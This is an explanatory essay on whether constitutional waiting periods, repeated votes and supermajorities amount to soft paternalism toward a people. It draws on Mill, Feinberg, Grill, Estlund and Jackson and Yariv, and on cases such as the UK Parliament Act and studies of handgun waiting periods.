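# Waiting periods, repeated votes and supermajorities: are they soft paternalism toward a people?

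## Soft and hard paternalism, and three ways to slow a vote

Most democracies settle everyday questions with one vote and a bare majority, but make a few large decisions harder to take. To amend its constitution, a country may have to wait some months, vote a second time, or win 60% of the votes where 51% would pass an ordinary law. Defenders of such rules usually say the rules give a people time to think and leave the decision to them. Philosophers describe this kind of interference in terms they developed for individuals, such as smokers, motorcyclists without helmets, and people who want to end their own lives. Their central distinction is between soft and hard paternalism.

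### What paternalism is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented to it, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or promote their interests. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is a standard example, provided that lawmakers passed it for the riders' sake.

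All three conditions have unclear cases. If a wife hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, she acts for his good and without his consent, but it is unclear whether she limits his liberty, since the pills are hers. Acting without someone's consent also differs from acting against their refusal, because a person who doesn't know about an interference has neither agreed to it nor refused it. And the word "only" is probably too strong. Legislators can back a helmet law both for the rider's sake and for the sake of the driver who would otherwise have to live with having killed him. Many laws are partly paternalistic, and a constitutional rule that protects voters from their own haste and a minority from the voters may be too.

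### The man on the bridge

Most discussions start from a case in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). An officer sees a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn him. The officer may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

Mill limited the officer's use of force. If harm is possible but not certain, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so the officer should warn him but not stop him. The exceptions are a child, someone delirious, and someone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that keeps him from reflecting. The officer may therefore use force only if the man is sure to come to harm and there is no time to warn him, or if he is in no condition to take in a warning.

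Later writers turned the story into a series of steps. Glod's *Soft Paternalism* describes stopping the man, telling him about the bridge, and letting him go if he still wants to cross. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the walker speaks only Japanese, so the people on the bank have to hold him until they can find out what he knows. If he knows about the bridge and is crossing because he wants to die, a soft paternalist must let him go, while a hard paternalist thinks it permissible, at least sometimes, to keep holding him.

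Soft paternalism is interfering only to make sure that a choice is informed and voluntary, and standing aside once it is. Hard paternalism is interfering for someone's good even when the choice is informed and voluntary. The two officers do the same thing for the first minute, and an onlooker could not tell them apart until the man had answered.

### How voluntary is voluntary enough?

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gives the standard account of the soft position in *Harm to Self* (1986). On this view, the state may prevent someone from harming himself only if his conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or if a temporary intervention is necessary to find out whether it is voluntary. The test is whether the choice is really his, not whether it is wise. A choice that comes from ignorance, coercion, drugs or derangement may be as foreign to him as one somebody else made.

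Feinberg gives the example of a man who agrees to a dangerous proposal while drunk and ill-informed. Others may hold up the deal until they know what he really wants. If he agrees again the next morning, sober and informed, a soft paternalist has no grounds left for stopping him, and anyone who still wants to stop him is a hard paternalist. Feinberg therefore thought that soft paternalism "is really no kind of paternalism at all". He would have preferred to call it soft anti-paternalism, and kept the usual name only to avoid confusing people.

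On this account, voluntariness is a matter of degree. A choice is most voluntary when a normal adult in full control of his faculties knows every relevant fact, faces no coercive pressure and chooses calmly, without compulsion or misunderstanding. The least voluntary cases are those of someone knocked off his feet by an explosion, or someone who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs thinking it is salt. Nearly all actual choices fall in between. Ignorance, haste, strong passion, pressure from other people, drink, exhaustion and illness all make a choice less voluntary.

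Haste fits awkwardly on that list. Feinberg's ideal chooser deliberates, but Feinberg also describes people who authentically prefer a life of impulse and risk to one of careful prudence. He counts their quick decisions as voluntary because they are in character and express settled values. Haste is therefore a reason to suspect that something has gone wrong with a choice, but does not prove it.

Hard and soft paternalists both leave reasonable risks alone, including those people run while fatigued or drunk, and both would interfere with a drunk who drives at high speed down an empty private road. They disagree about risks that are both unreasonable and voluntary, which hard paternalists are inclined to prohibit and soft paternalists to permit. Feinberg tentatively offers smoking as an example. Soft paternalists can still treat an extreme and manifestly unreasonable risk as a sign that the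 person's reasoning may be impaired.

Soft paternalism then depends on how voluntary a choice must be to be protected from interference, and this standard can be set too low or too high. Aristotle called an act voluntary if the agent was neither under compulsion nor ignorant of the circumstances. By that standard, people who are drunk or enraged act voluntarily, and nobody could justify stopping them. Aristotle's notion of deliberate choice is far more demanding, and Feinberg used it in a 1971 paper but later gave it up. So few actions meet it that interference would very often be justified, and soft paternalism would differ little in practice from hard paternalism.

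This looks like the weakest point in the soft position. Someone can keep its vocabulary while raising the standard for a voluntary choice until no choice he dislikes meets it. Trout's *A Restriction Maybe, But Is It Paternalism?* moves some way in that direction by suggesting that ordinary cognitive biases may make the choices of competent adults less than voluntary, so that correcting for them need not be paternalism. Everybody has such biases, so a great many choices would be open to correction. Trout does set a limit, which is that an intervention is warranted if a fully informed person would have decided differently. "Fully informed" here means as informed as people of normal intelligence can be with reasonable time and effort. But somebody still has to guess what that person would have chosen, whereas the officer on the bridge can ask.

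### Nudges are something else

People often confuse soft paternalism with libertarian paternalism, the name that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler gave in 2003 to steering people's choices without removing any options. Their instrument is the nudge, a change in how options are presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding anything or changing economic incentives much. For example, a cafeteria can put healthy food at eye level, or an employer can enrol all staff in the pension plan and let anyone opt out. Automatic enrolment raises savings because people tend to stay with the default.

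The nudger is gentler than the soft paternalist, who may briefly use force, but also more ambitious. The officer, a soft paternalist, wants the man to know about the bridge and has no stake in what he does next, so he fails only if the man never learns about it. The employer wants the employee to save more, and although she is supposed to want this too, the scheme works even if she never thinks about it.

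The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that nudging may not be paternalism on the definition above, since a warning on a cigarette packet interferes with nobody's liberty, and that "benevolence" would be as good a word for it. Nudging and soft paternalism do overlap on warnings. Sunstein counts warnings, like disclosures, as nudges, and a soft paternalist also uses them when there is time.

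### A sale at the front door

Suppose a salesman spends an hour in a retired teacher's hallway, trying to sell her a €2,000 water filter. He says the price is good for tonight only, and she signs. The law gives her fourteen days to cancel for any reason and get her money back.

Several of the usual impairments are present. She does not know what filters cost elsewhere, she decided in a hurry, and it is hard to say no to a man standing in one's house. Consumer law gives her two weeks to recover from these, much as the drunk man has until the next morning to sober up. She can look up prices and ask her daughter, and the salesman is gone. If she still wants the filter on the fifteenth day, it is hers for good, even if everyone she knows thinks it a waste of money.

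The law barely restricts the teacher. If she cannot waive her right to cancel, she loses the chance to trade it for a discount, but the main burden falls on the salesman, who cannot count on the money for two weeks. Feinberg uses the term "indirect paternalism" for restricting one person to protect another from her own consent. Nobody checks whether a buyer was flustered, so a woman who had studied water filters for a month gets the same fourteen days. Trout points out that voluntariness comes in degrees but administering the law requires clear lines, which is why sixteen-year-olds cannot vote even though some of them would process the political information better than many adults. A crude line does little harm here, because a well-prepared buyer can ignore the right to cancel.

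The law could instead require the teacher to confirm the sale in writing after the fourteen days. Then even a well-prepared buyer would have to wait, and someone who forgot the letter would lose a filter she wanted. This would still be soft paternalism, because the buyer's own considered decision would settle the matter. The law could go further and require a certificate from a financial adviser. Mill objected to a similar rule for poisons. He accepted a warning label because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what is in the bottle, but he thought that requiring a doctor's certificate in every case would make the purchase always expensive and sometimes impossible. He also objected to taxing drink to discourage people from buying it, because such a tax differs from prohibition only in degree. The same objection would apply to a tax meant to discourage doorstep buying.

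Finally, the legislature might ban doorstep sales. The teacher then could not buy from this particular salesman even if she had compared prices for a month and calmly decided that she wanted to. If the legislature passed the ban for her own good, it is hard paternalism. If legislators passed it because salesmen lie about their filters, they are protecting her from a wrong that somebody else does to her, which is not paternalism on the definition above.

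A long enough delay can amount to a ban. A fourteen-day delay gives the buyer time to compare prices, but it would be hard to say the same of a five-year delay. One might reply that two weeks is too trivial to need defending. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argues similarly for making sailors carry life preservers, since a trivial loss of freedom lowers their risk of harm. Feinberg disagrees, holding that when a choice belongs to the person alone, no interference with it is trivial. On his view, even a fourteen-day delay requires real doubt about whether the choice was the buyer's own.

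### Three devices

A proposal has a simple majority when it gets more votes for than against, even if the count is 1,000,001 to 1,000,000. The status quo is the arrangement that stays in force if the proposal fails. It need not be old, popular or good. If a country abolished the death penalty last year and now votes on restoring it, the status quo is abolition.

A waiting period is a fixed time that must pass before a decision is made or takes effect. In Switzerland, for instance, an ordinary federal law cannot take effect for 100 days, during which 50,000 voters can demand a referendum on it.

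A repeated-vote rule requires the same proposal to pass twice, often with an election in between. Sweden's parliament amends the country's fundamental laws this way.

A supermajority is a required share of the votes above one half, such as 60% or two thirds. Amendments to Florida's constitution need 60% of the vote, so a proposal that wins 59% fails.

It is far from obvious that one can speak of paternalism toward a whole people. If one can, do these devices delay a choice only until it is informed and voluntary, as the officer on the bridge does? Or do some of them keep blocking a choice that is already informed and voluntary, or exist for reasons unrelated to the voters' own good?

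## Can a people be treated paternalistically?

Mill's officer and the man on the bridge are two people, and the officer can ask the man what he knows. A country that makes itself wait is a harder case. Suppose the citizens of a small country vote 55 to 45 to leave a customs union. Their constitution delays the exit for six months, during which they may vote again and cancel it. There are three reasons to doubt that this is paternalism of any kind: the country seems to be acting on itself, the vote also affects the people who voted against leaving, and a country has no mind that could be hasty.

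### A people acting on itself

The doubt about self-interference makes a short argument:

1. Paternalism takes two parties, one who interferes and one who has to put up with it.
2. A people that writes a waiting period into its constitution limits only its own choices.
3. So nobody is interfering with anybody else, and the waiting period is not paternalistic.

The problem is the second step, which treats "the people" as one party. Sometimes a parliament, a constituent assembly or a foreign occupier wrote the rule without asking the voters. Where voters did approve it, some voted against it, and many of those who live under it today were not yet born. The comparison with Ulysses at the mast, and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's criticism of it, mostly concern how a people can bind its later self, but the rule also binds those who voted against it, from the day it takes effect.

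Philosophers who wrote about such cases in the 1980s tended to judge them by whether the majority consented. Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, calls this the willing majority view and attributes it to Richard Arneson, Gerald Dworkin and Feinberg. A rule that interferes with and benefits every member of a group is not paternalistic, on this view, if a majority consents and the rule-makers acted for that majority's benefit, although it may be unfair to the people who refused. The usual examples are laws against duelling and the fluoridation of drinking water. On the same view, a waiting period approved by referendum is not paternalistic.

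Grill doubts the willing majority view. A ban on a rare and dangerous drug, for example, slightly lowers an already tiny risk for most people, who welcome it, and removes a large risk for a few likely users, who oppose it. The view classes the ban as non-paternalistic, even though the people it mainly protects object to it. People's reasons for consenting matter too. Suppose 70% of voters approve a waiting period, 30% because they know they get carried away, and 40% because they think other people do and want to save them from regret. Those 40% are using their consent to protect others against their will, but the willing majority view treats them as consenting on their own behalf.

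Grill's remedy is to ask whether a rule is paternalistic toward each member separately. Most people who buy a chainsaw are glad that the law keeps unsafe ones off the market, and the law is not paternalistic toward them, but it is toward a libertarian customer who would rather judge for himself. Likewise, the objection that a waiting period isn't paternalistic holds for voters who wanted the rule for their own sake, but not for those who opposed it and whom the others are protecting for their own good.

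Collective self-binding is a more constructive version of the idea that a people acts on itself. In *On the justification and possibilities of soft paternalism* (2015), an essay on Verfassungsblog, the economist Gebhard Kirchgässner argues that it is the only justification available so far for a government to interfere when nobody else's interests are at stake. He takes the idea from a 1983 article by Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky. People have preferences about their own preferences. Somebody who wants a cigarette now may also wish that he didn't, and he can vote for a law that favours his reflective preference over the momentary one. *Paternalism, self-paternalism, and the state* (Brennan and Lomasky 2012), a later treatment, starts from the economist Frank Knight's remark that the most troublesome thing people want is to have the right wants. Kirchgässner points out that Swiss voters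 have approved many paternalistic measures in referendums, and he thinks that no democracy could forbid a majority to bind itself.

Kirchgässner writes about pensions, smoking and organ donation, but the argument extends fairly easily to constitutions. Voters adopt a six-month wait in a calm year because they foresee an excited one. The weak point is that a smoker's reflective and present preferences belong to one person, whereas few of the voters who adopted the wait may be among the 55% who now want to leave the customs union. If so, some people's reflective preferences are holding back other people's present ones, and there are two parties after all. Self-binding can justify the wait only to the extent that the people it holds back accepted it or can still repeal it.

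### Choosing for everyone else

Protecting people from somebody else's choice is not paternalism, so the ban on doorstep sales was not paternalistic insofar as it was aimed at lying salesmen. A majority's choice also affects those who voted against it, so a rule that slows the majority down may be ordinary protection of the minority. Unlike a man who crosses an unsafe bridge and risks only his own life, voters who take a country out of a customs union change prices and jobs for the 45% who wanted to stay.

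In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, the philosopher David Estlund (2019) denies that citizens of a democracy obey only themselves. Each of them is subject to all the others. Democracy is distinctive for its "symmetrical subjection", in which no one has legal power over another person that the other lacks in return. People have a strong claim to be left alone when they choose only for themselves. Voting means taking a share in ruling others, so on Estlund's account the claim to do it without interference is far weaker. How much weaker depends on the subject of the vote. A town's vote on a street name gives hardly anybody power over anybody else, while a vote on the speed limit leads to fines for people who break it.

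Estlund uses "paternalism" more broadly than usual, to cover interference meant to spare someone a moral mistake as well as an imprudent one. A delay that kept a majority from wronging a minority would therefore count as paternalism, though it wouldn't under the narrower definition, which requires the interference to be for the person's own good.

The objection is right about part of what these rules do, and two of Grill's examples help to separate out the rest. In one, A wants to hit B, B wants to hit C, and C wants to hit A. Someone who holds them apart interferes with all three and benefits all three, but this isn't paternalism, because each benefits only from the restraint on another. In the other example, supporters of rival sports clubs want to fight each other, and the risk is part of what they take pride in, so anyone who separates them for their own good is being paternalistic.

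The 45% who voted to stay are like the punchers' victims, and a delay protects them from other people. The 55% are more like the two supporters. They want the same thing to happen and will have to live with it, so the same delay is paternalistic toward them if it is meant to spare them regret.

A rule's effect on the minority gives some idea of which purpose it serves. If the 55% hold firm for six months, the country still leaves. The 45% have gained some useful time to campaign and rearrange their businesses, but little safety. A veto would protect them better. A six-month wait makes more sense as a way to find out whether the 55% mean it.

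### No single mind

The remaining objection would rule out soft paternalism in particular:

1. Soft paternalism is justified only if a choice may have been ignorant, hasty or otherwise less than voluntary.
2. Only someone with a mind can be ignorant or hasty.
3. A people has no mind apart from its members' minds, and what passes for its choice is a count of their votes.
4. So there is nothing in a people's choice for soft paternalism to correct.

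Few philosophers would dispute step 3. Estlund calls the idea of the people as one agent with its own right to govern itself "vivid but unviable". He adds that even if such an agent existed and governed itself, its members would still be ruled by something other than themselves. Grill allows that collective agents may exist but does not rely on them, and he defines a group as any collection of more than one person.

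The argument fails because step 4 does not follow from step 3. Even if a people has no mind, many of its members may be ignorant or in a hurry. Suppose that 15 of the 55 percentage points for exit came from voters who didn't know that the customs union also covered medicines. Without them, exit would have had 40% support and lost. A delay gives those voters time to find out, and toward them it is soft paternalism. The other 40% already knew, so the delay doesn't help them. Grill compares them to someone who sometimes has trouble sleeping and shares a house with a suicidal person. If a friend removes the sleeping pills to protect the suicidal person, the poor sleeper suffers collateral damage, because the friend wasn't trying to benefit him.

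Economics offers a second, odder answer, in which the group goes wrong although none of its members does. Economists describe patience by a discount factor, the weight a person gives now to a benefit one year away. Suppose two people own a forest together, one with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and the other with 0.5. Each is consistent, always making the same trade-off between one year and the next. They decide jointly by averaging their weights.

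| Years from now | Patient owner | Impatient owner | Average | Average, relative to the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

They can sell the timber in two years for a benefit of 100, or in three years for 130. Today, the earlier sale is worth 53 to the pair and the later one about 56, so they plan to wait. After two years, the choice is between 100 at once and 130 in a year, which the pair values at 130 × 0.70 = 91, so they sell. Neither owner has learned anything or changed their mind, since the patient one always wanted to wait and the impatient one to sell.

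The last column shows why the plan broke down. The impatient owner discounts distant years to almost nothing, so the patient owner's view nearly decides how the pair ranks year two against year three in advance. Once year two arrives, it is the present for both of them, so the impatient owner's view carries full weight again and the pair abandons its patient plan.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that a group shows what they call present bias whenever it maximises a weighted average of its members' benefits, the members value the benefits alike, and at least two members with some weight differ in patience. If a population's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a benefit *t* years away is 1/(1 + *t*). This pattern is called hyperbolic discounting, and psychologists have also found it in studies of impulsive individuals.

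One might try to repair this by giving the group a single, fixed discount factor, but Jackson and Yariv show that this has a drawback. The table uses their example with round numbers filled in. Three budgets spread spending over three years, and the table gives each budget's total value to members with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Discount factor | A: 100, 100, 100 | B: 101, 94, 106 | C: 102, 94, 103 |
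|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only this year counts) | 100 | 101 | 102 |
| 0.5 | 175 | 174.5 | 174.75 |
| 1 (all years count equally) | 300 | 301 | 299 |

Suppose first that the group consists only of the members with discount factors 0 and 1, and that it uses their average, 0.5. It will choose budget A over B, although both members prefer B. Jackson and Yariv's theorem generalises this. If a group's ranking of plans is consistent over time and never goes against a unanimous preference, the group must use one member's discount factor. If the members all differ in patience, that member is in effect a dictator.

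Voting doesn't give the three members a consistent ranking. B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each by two votes to one, so the outcome depends on which pair they vote on last. Jackson and Yariv find such cycles under majority rule whenever no majority shares a discount factor and the range of possible plans is wide enough. They extend the result to supermajority rules.

They also ran an experiment in which each subject chose payments for other people. They set the recipients' patience by giving coloured tokens different values. For a recipient with a discount factor of 0.9, a blue token was worth one cent, a red one 0.9 cents and a grey one 0.81. About three quarters of the subjects chose with a present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent. Although one person choosing for others is not an electorate, the finding suggests that the bias comes naturally to people who try to be fair to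 both the patient and the impatient.

Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, point out that a group can be consistent if it stops re-evaluating the future at each date. The forest owners could keep using the weights from the day they made the plan, and then they would wait for the 130. But in year two they would still be counting the impatient owner's benefit at 0.25 and the patient owner's at 0.81, the weights from two years earlier. A constitution that holds a people to its founders' plan has a similar effect on those whose present preferences it overrides.

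Jackson and Yariv conclude that groups which decide without a dictator will reverse their decisions unless they have some way to commit themselves. This answers the objection well, since a group can evidently go back on its own plans without having a mind. It is a much weaker argument for soft paternalism, because the impatient owner has made no mistake and no amount of information would change his view. A rule that held the pair to its plan would favour the patient owner over him. The model is also about spreading benefits over time, so it fits a single vote on a customs union only loosely.

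### If voters are worse than shoppers

If paternalism toward a people makes sense, some philosophers think it would justify much more than waiting periods. In *Why Paternalists Must Endorse Epistocracy* (2022), Jason Brennan (not the Geoffrey Brennan of the self-binding argument) and Christopher Freiman argue that anyone who would tax soda, ban cigarettes or force people to save for retirement must also accept restrictions on voting. Epistocracy means giving more political power to those who know more. Paternalists justify interfering with shoppers on the grounds that biases make people bad at pursuing their own ends, but voters have the same biases and probably know less. A smoker suffers most of the harm from smoking, while a voter almost never changes the result, so he has little reason to find out whether he is right. Brennan and Freiman conclude that paternalists who won't interfere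 more with voters must interfere less with shoppers.

A critic might say that nobody can protect Bob from his own vote, because his vote makes no difference. Brennan and Freiman answer with a variation on Mill's bridge example. A hundred marathon runners are about to cross a bridge that can carry ten, and nobody can warn them. No single runner determines whether the bridge collapses, yet it seems right to fence it off for the runners' own sake.

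In *Consistent Paternalists Should Back Restrictions on Voters, Too*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the legal scholar Ilya Somin finds the argument largely persuasive. He notes that paternalistic limits on voting already exist, since children may not vote and most immigrants must first pass a civics test. He stresses that Brennan and Freiman do not necessarily favour either kind of paternalism. Somin would rather let people choose between jurisdictions by moving, which gives them a reason to inform themselves.

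The best reply uses Estlund's distinction. A democracy's soda tax gives nobody power over anyone who lacks the same power in return, because every citizen had one vote on the tax and every citizen pays it. Giving graduates two votes does create that inequality, so accepting the tax doesn't commit anyone to accepting the extra votes. Estlund offers this as an opening for democrats rather than a proof. He thinks that a large enough gap in competence could in principle justify unequal power, as it does with children, and that defenders of democracy have to say why the threshold should not be higher.

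Soft paternalists can reply that the argument applies to people who override choices, while they want only to make sure that choices are informed and voluntary. They can slow down a vote or send every household a leaflet and still leave each citizen with one vote. This reply is weaker if they accept Trout's view of ordinary biases, because almost every vote would then be open to correction.

Brennan and Freiman's account of why voters know so little also casts doubt on waiting periods, which work well against haste but may do little about lack of interest. The retired teacher with the water filter has €2,000 at stake, so she will probably look up some prices in her fortnight. A voter given six more months to think about a customs union has hardly any more reason to read about it.

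### Four questions

Whether a rule is paternalistic depends partly on why people made it, and with constitutions that is often impossible to find out. Hundreds of legislators may vote for the same law, some for the voters' sake, some out of party loyalty and some for their careers. Grill calls this the diversity problem. Grill also discusses the philosopher Douglas Husak's point that a law's supporters may change their reasons while the law stays the same. It is easier to examine how a rule works, so the later sections ask the following four questions about every device. The questions draw on the arguments above, but the list is this reference's own.

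1. What defect in the choice does the device answer? Feinberg allows interference only if there is reason to think that ignorance, haste, pressure or something similar has impaired the choice. Jackson and Yariv add defects that a group can have although its members don't.
2. Does the device end once the defect is gone? This is the officer letting go of the man on the bridge, and Feinberg's drunk being free to confirm the deal when he is sober.
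3. Who set it, and who can lift it? The question comes from the objection that a people acts on itself, and from Brennan and Lomasky's idea of self-binding.
4. Does it burden all options equally? Here the source is partly the worry about protecting minorities and partly voting theory. Jackson and Yariv cite a theorem of 1952 by Kenneth May, according to which majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never counts a gain in support against an option. The second of these conditions is neutrality: if every voter changed sides, the result would change sides too.

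A device is soft paternalism only if there are good answers to the first two questions. The third helps determine whether it is paternalism at all, since a rule that people chose for themselves and can repeal at will hardly interferes with them. The fourth is a check on honesty, because someone who wants the country to stay in the customs union can also say he only wants people to think it over.

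The six-month wait does reasonably well on the first two. Some voters had not heard about the medicines, and the wait ends on a fixed date even if they still haven't. How it does on the third depends largely on whether today's voters can change the constitution. It does worst on the fourth, because there would have been no wait if the vote had gone 55 to 45 for staying. A defender could reply that a country that stays can still leave next year, while one that has left may not get back in, but he would have to show that this is true of this customs union.

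## Waiting periods

The six-month delay in the customs-union example can help only if something affects the decision in the meantime. Defenders of waiting periods point to four such effects, which need different amounts of time.

### What happens while people wait

A waiting period may let passions fade. Anger and fear usually weaken with time alone, and a few days or weeks may be enough.

During a waiting period, new information may arrive. For example, hospitals might work out where they would buy medicines outside the customs union. The wait must be long enough for them to find out, and it helps only if somebody investigates and voters pay attention to the answer. The gain from learning something before an irreversible step is part of what economists call option value.

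The wait before a Swiss law takes effect gives its opponents time to organise and collect signatures for a referendum. This protects people from somebody else's decision, so it isn't paternalism, although their campaign may also tell the law's supporters something they didn't know.

Drafting errors may surface during the wait. Suppose the law on leaving the customs union also repeals, by mistake, the rules for inspecting imported meat. The voters knew what they wanted, but the text doesn't deliver it. Correcting the text gives the majority what it chose, so this isn't paternalism either. The correction mostly requires lawyers and officials to read the law before it takes effect.

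A three-day wait would help with anger but with little else. Someone who defends a two-year wait as a check on passion is probably relying on one of the other three reasons for waiting, or would rather the change didn't happen.

### Madison's senate and Elster's passions

The classic defence of delay comes from James Madison's *Federalist, no. 63*, published in March 1788 as one of a series of essays in favour of ratifying the American constitution. Madison argued that a senate could, among other things, defend a people against "their own temporary errors and delusions". Passion, the hope of illicit gain or the lies of self-interested men may lead a people to demand measures that it will later be the first to condemn. He thought a calm and respected body should then delay the measure until the public can reason clearly again. Such a body, he wrote, would have spared the citizens of Athens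 much anguish. They decreed "the hemlock on one day, and statues on the next", which is probably an allusion to Socrates.

A waiting period resembles Feinberg's example of someone who makes a deal while drunk and may confirm it in the morning, when sober. Madison holds that the "cool and deliberate sense of the community" should win in the end, so the senate may suspend the people's choice but not replace it.

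Two things make the fit less exact. First, Madison lists lies as well as passion, and a lie doesn't wear off the way anger does. He concedes that the people of a large country, who are less likely to catch a violent passion from one another, may stay under the influence of a falsehood for longer. Waiting helps them only if someone uses the time to refute it. Second, nothing in the American constitution obliges senators to let a bill through after any number of months, and a senate that keeps rejecting a bill is overriding the people's choice rather than suspending it. Madison had to trust the senators, and the pressure of settled opinion, to keep the interruption temporary.

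In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster argues that strong emotions tend to be short-lived and bring an urge to act immediately. A delay keeps the person from acting while the urge is at its strongest. Seneca recommended delay as the best remedy for anger. But someone who is furious will not choose to wait, so the rule has to be in place beforehand. Elster treats delay as one of several ways people guard against their own passions. They can also remove an option or make it more expensive, but those methods still restrict them after they have calmed down.

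Delay is much less effective against hatreds and prejudices that last for years. It may also do little after a referendum, because the campaign usually lasts months and most of the cooling off can happen before the vote. On Elster's account, a wait is most useful where a decision can follow an event within days, as when a parliament legislates after a terrorist attack.

### The House of Lords

Britain's upper chamber, the House of Lords, is unelected, and until 1911 it could veto any bill that the elected House of Commons had passed. After it blocked the government's budget in 1909, the conflict led to the Parliament Act 1911, which replaced the veto over most bills with a power to delay them. The rationale, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank, is that the Lords can ask the Commons to think again, but the elected chamber ultimately gets its way.

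The procedure for an ordinary bill, as explained in the Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024), is as follows.

1. The Commons passes the bill and sends it to the Lords at least a month before the parliamentary session ends. A session usually lasts about a year.
2. The Lords vote the bill down, fail to finish with it, or insist on amendments that the Commons won't accept.
3. In the next session, the Commons passes the same bill again. It may make changes that the passage of time requires, and it may adopt the Lords' amendments, but otherwise the text must stay as it was. At least a year must separate the Commons' vote on the principle of the bill in the first session from its final vote in the second.
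4. The Lords receive the bill again, at least a month before the end of that session, and can still agree to it.
5. If they don't, the Speaker of the Commons certifies that the bill has met the conditions, and the monarch gives formal assent without the Lords' consent.

In effect, the Lords can hold up a bill for at least 13 months. They can hold up bills purely about tax and spending for one month. The procedure does not cover bills that start in the Lords, or any bill to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years. Because of the second exception, the Lords keep a full veto if a Commons majority tries to postpone an election beyond that limit.

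Under the 1911 Act, the Commons had to pass a bill in three successive sessions. After the Second World War, the Labour government feared for its plans to nationalise industries and proposed reducing this to two. The Lords rejected the change in June and September 1948, according to UK Parliament, but they could only delay it, and the Commons enacted it in 1949 through the 1911 procedure. Some constitutional lawyers doubted that the 1911 Act could be used to amend itself, and the courts did not settle the question until 2005, when they upheld the 1949 Act in a case about the ban on hunting with dogs.

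Parliament has used the procedure only seven times since 1911. On three other occasions, the Commons brought a bill back and the Lords accepted it. The Hansard Society adds that the Lords often back down in the first session because they know they can lose in the second, and that nobody can accurately count how often this happens. Much of the delay's effect is therefore on bargaining. The threat of losing a year gives ministers a reason to accept amendments, which helps correct drafting errors and gives peers some influence over policy.

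### Guns and boxes

Nobody has randomly assigned waiting periods to countries, so the best evidence comes from individuals' decisions. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) covers every change in American states' waiting-period laws between 1970 and 2014. These laws typically make buyers wait two to seven days to receive a gun they have bought. The paper compares the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change over the same years in other states, adjusting for income, alcohol consumption, age and other factors.

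Gun homicides fell by about 17%, or 36 a year in the average state. Gun suicides fell by 7–11%, but this result disappeared when the model let each state have its own long-run trend. To check the homicide result, Luca and colleagues used the federal Brady Act, which created new five-day waits in 19 states in 1994. Because those states hadn't chosen the waits, it is less likely that some local change caused both the waits and the fall in deaths. The estimate was again 17%. Homicides by other means did not rise significantly.

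According to a summary in *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*, waiting periods may reduce firearm suicides, but the evidence that they reduce homicides is limited. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* by Powell (2026) estimates that handgun suicides rose by about 30% after Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour handgun wait in 2015. The result is only just statistically significant, and Wisconsin's own comparison supplies a tenth of the estimate, because no mix of other states closely matched its high rate before the repeal.

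A few days' delay in buying a gun probably saves some lives, but that doesn't show that nations choose better after a wait. Preventing homicides protects other people from the buyer, so only the weaker finding in the 2017 paper, on suicides, concerns paternalism. The researchers also counted deaths and did not follow buyers, so we can't tell whether the wait calmed buyers down or only kept them from using a gun. Only calming down has much of a parallel in a vote. The biggest difference is how success is measured. Almost everyone agrees that fewer gun deaths are better, but the country is evenly split on whether leaving the customs union or staying in it would be a mistake.

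Grossmann (2026), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, studied people who make rules for others. Each person in a representative sample of 2,702 Americans could cap how many of 25 boxes a stranger opened in a game. Each box the stranger opened was worth $20, but one box, chosen at random, wiped out all the winnings. Some rule-makers heard that the stranger would decide at once, others that he would decide after a day, and others that he would decide at once and could revise his choice the next day. A fourth group could choose whether to make him wait a day.

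On average, the rule-makers thought that a player should open 9.6 boxes and expected him to open 11.4. A player who cared only about average winnings would open 12 or 13, so the rule-makers wanted more caution from a player they already expected to be fairly cautious. They expected a day's reflection to reduce the number he opened by about one. Yet they set the same cap, about 17 or 18 boxes, whether or not the player had time to think, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but a very small difference.

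In the group that could impose a wait, 39% did so, and they set caps as strict as everyone else's. Only 13.5% of the group imposed a wait without a cap. The share of rule-makers who interfered with the player was 68% when they could only set a cap and 78% when they could also impose a wait. Grossmann concludes that people add soft restrictions to hard ones instead of replacing the hard ones.

The experiment gives no evidence on whether waiting improves choices, because only four players played the game. Grossmann also cautions that the task called for cold calculation and that the rule-makers gave up nothing by combining the two rules. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt the common argument that a country with a waiting period can do without stricter limits. Constitution-makers who add a waiting period may well keep the supermajority too.

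### What waiting costs

The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill illustrates several of the drawbacks. It would have let adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live apply for help to die, subject to approval by two doctors and an expert panel. The Commons backed it by a majority of 55 in 2024 and 23 in 2025. In the Lords, peers tabled more than 1,200 amendments. LBC's *Over 100 peers say Lords 'failed' on assisted dying* reported that seven peers had tabled or sponsored over 800 of them. The bill ran out of time in April 2026 without a vote in the Lords. The MP Lauren Edwards then reintroduced it, and supporters hoped to use the Parliament Act if the Lords blocked it again, but the Commons rejected it on 11 September 2026 by 286 votes to 270.

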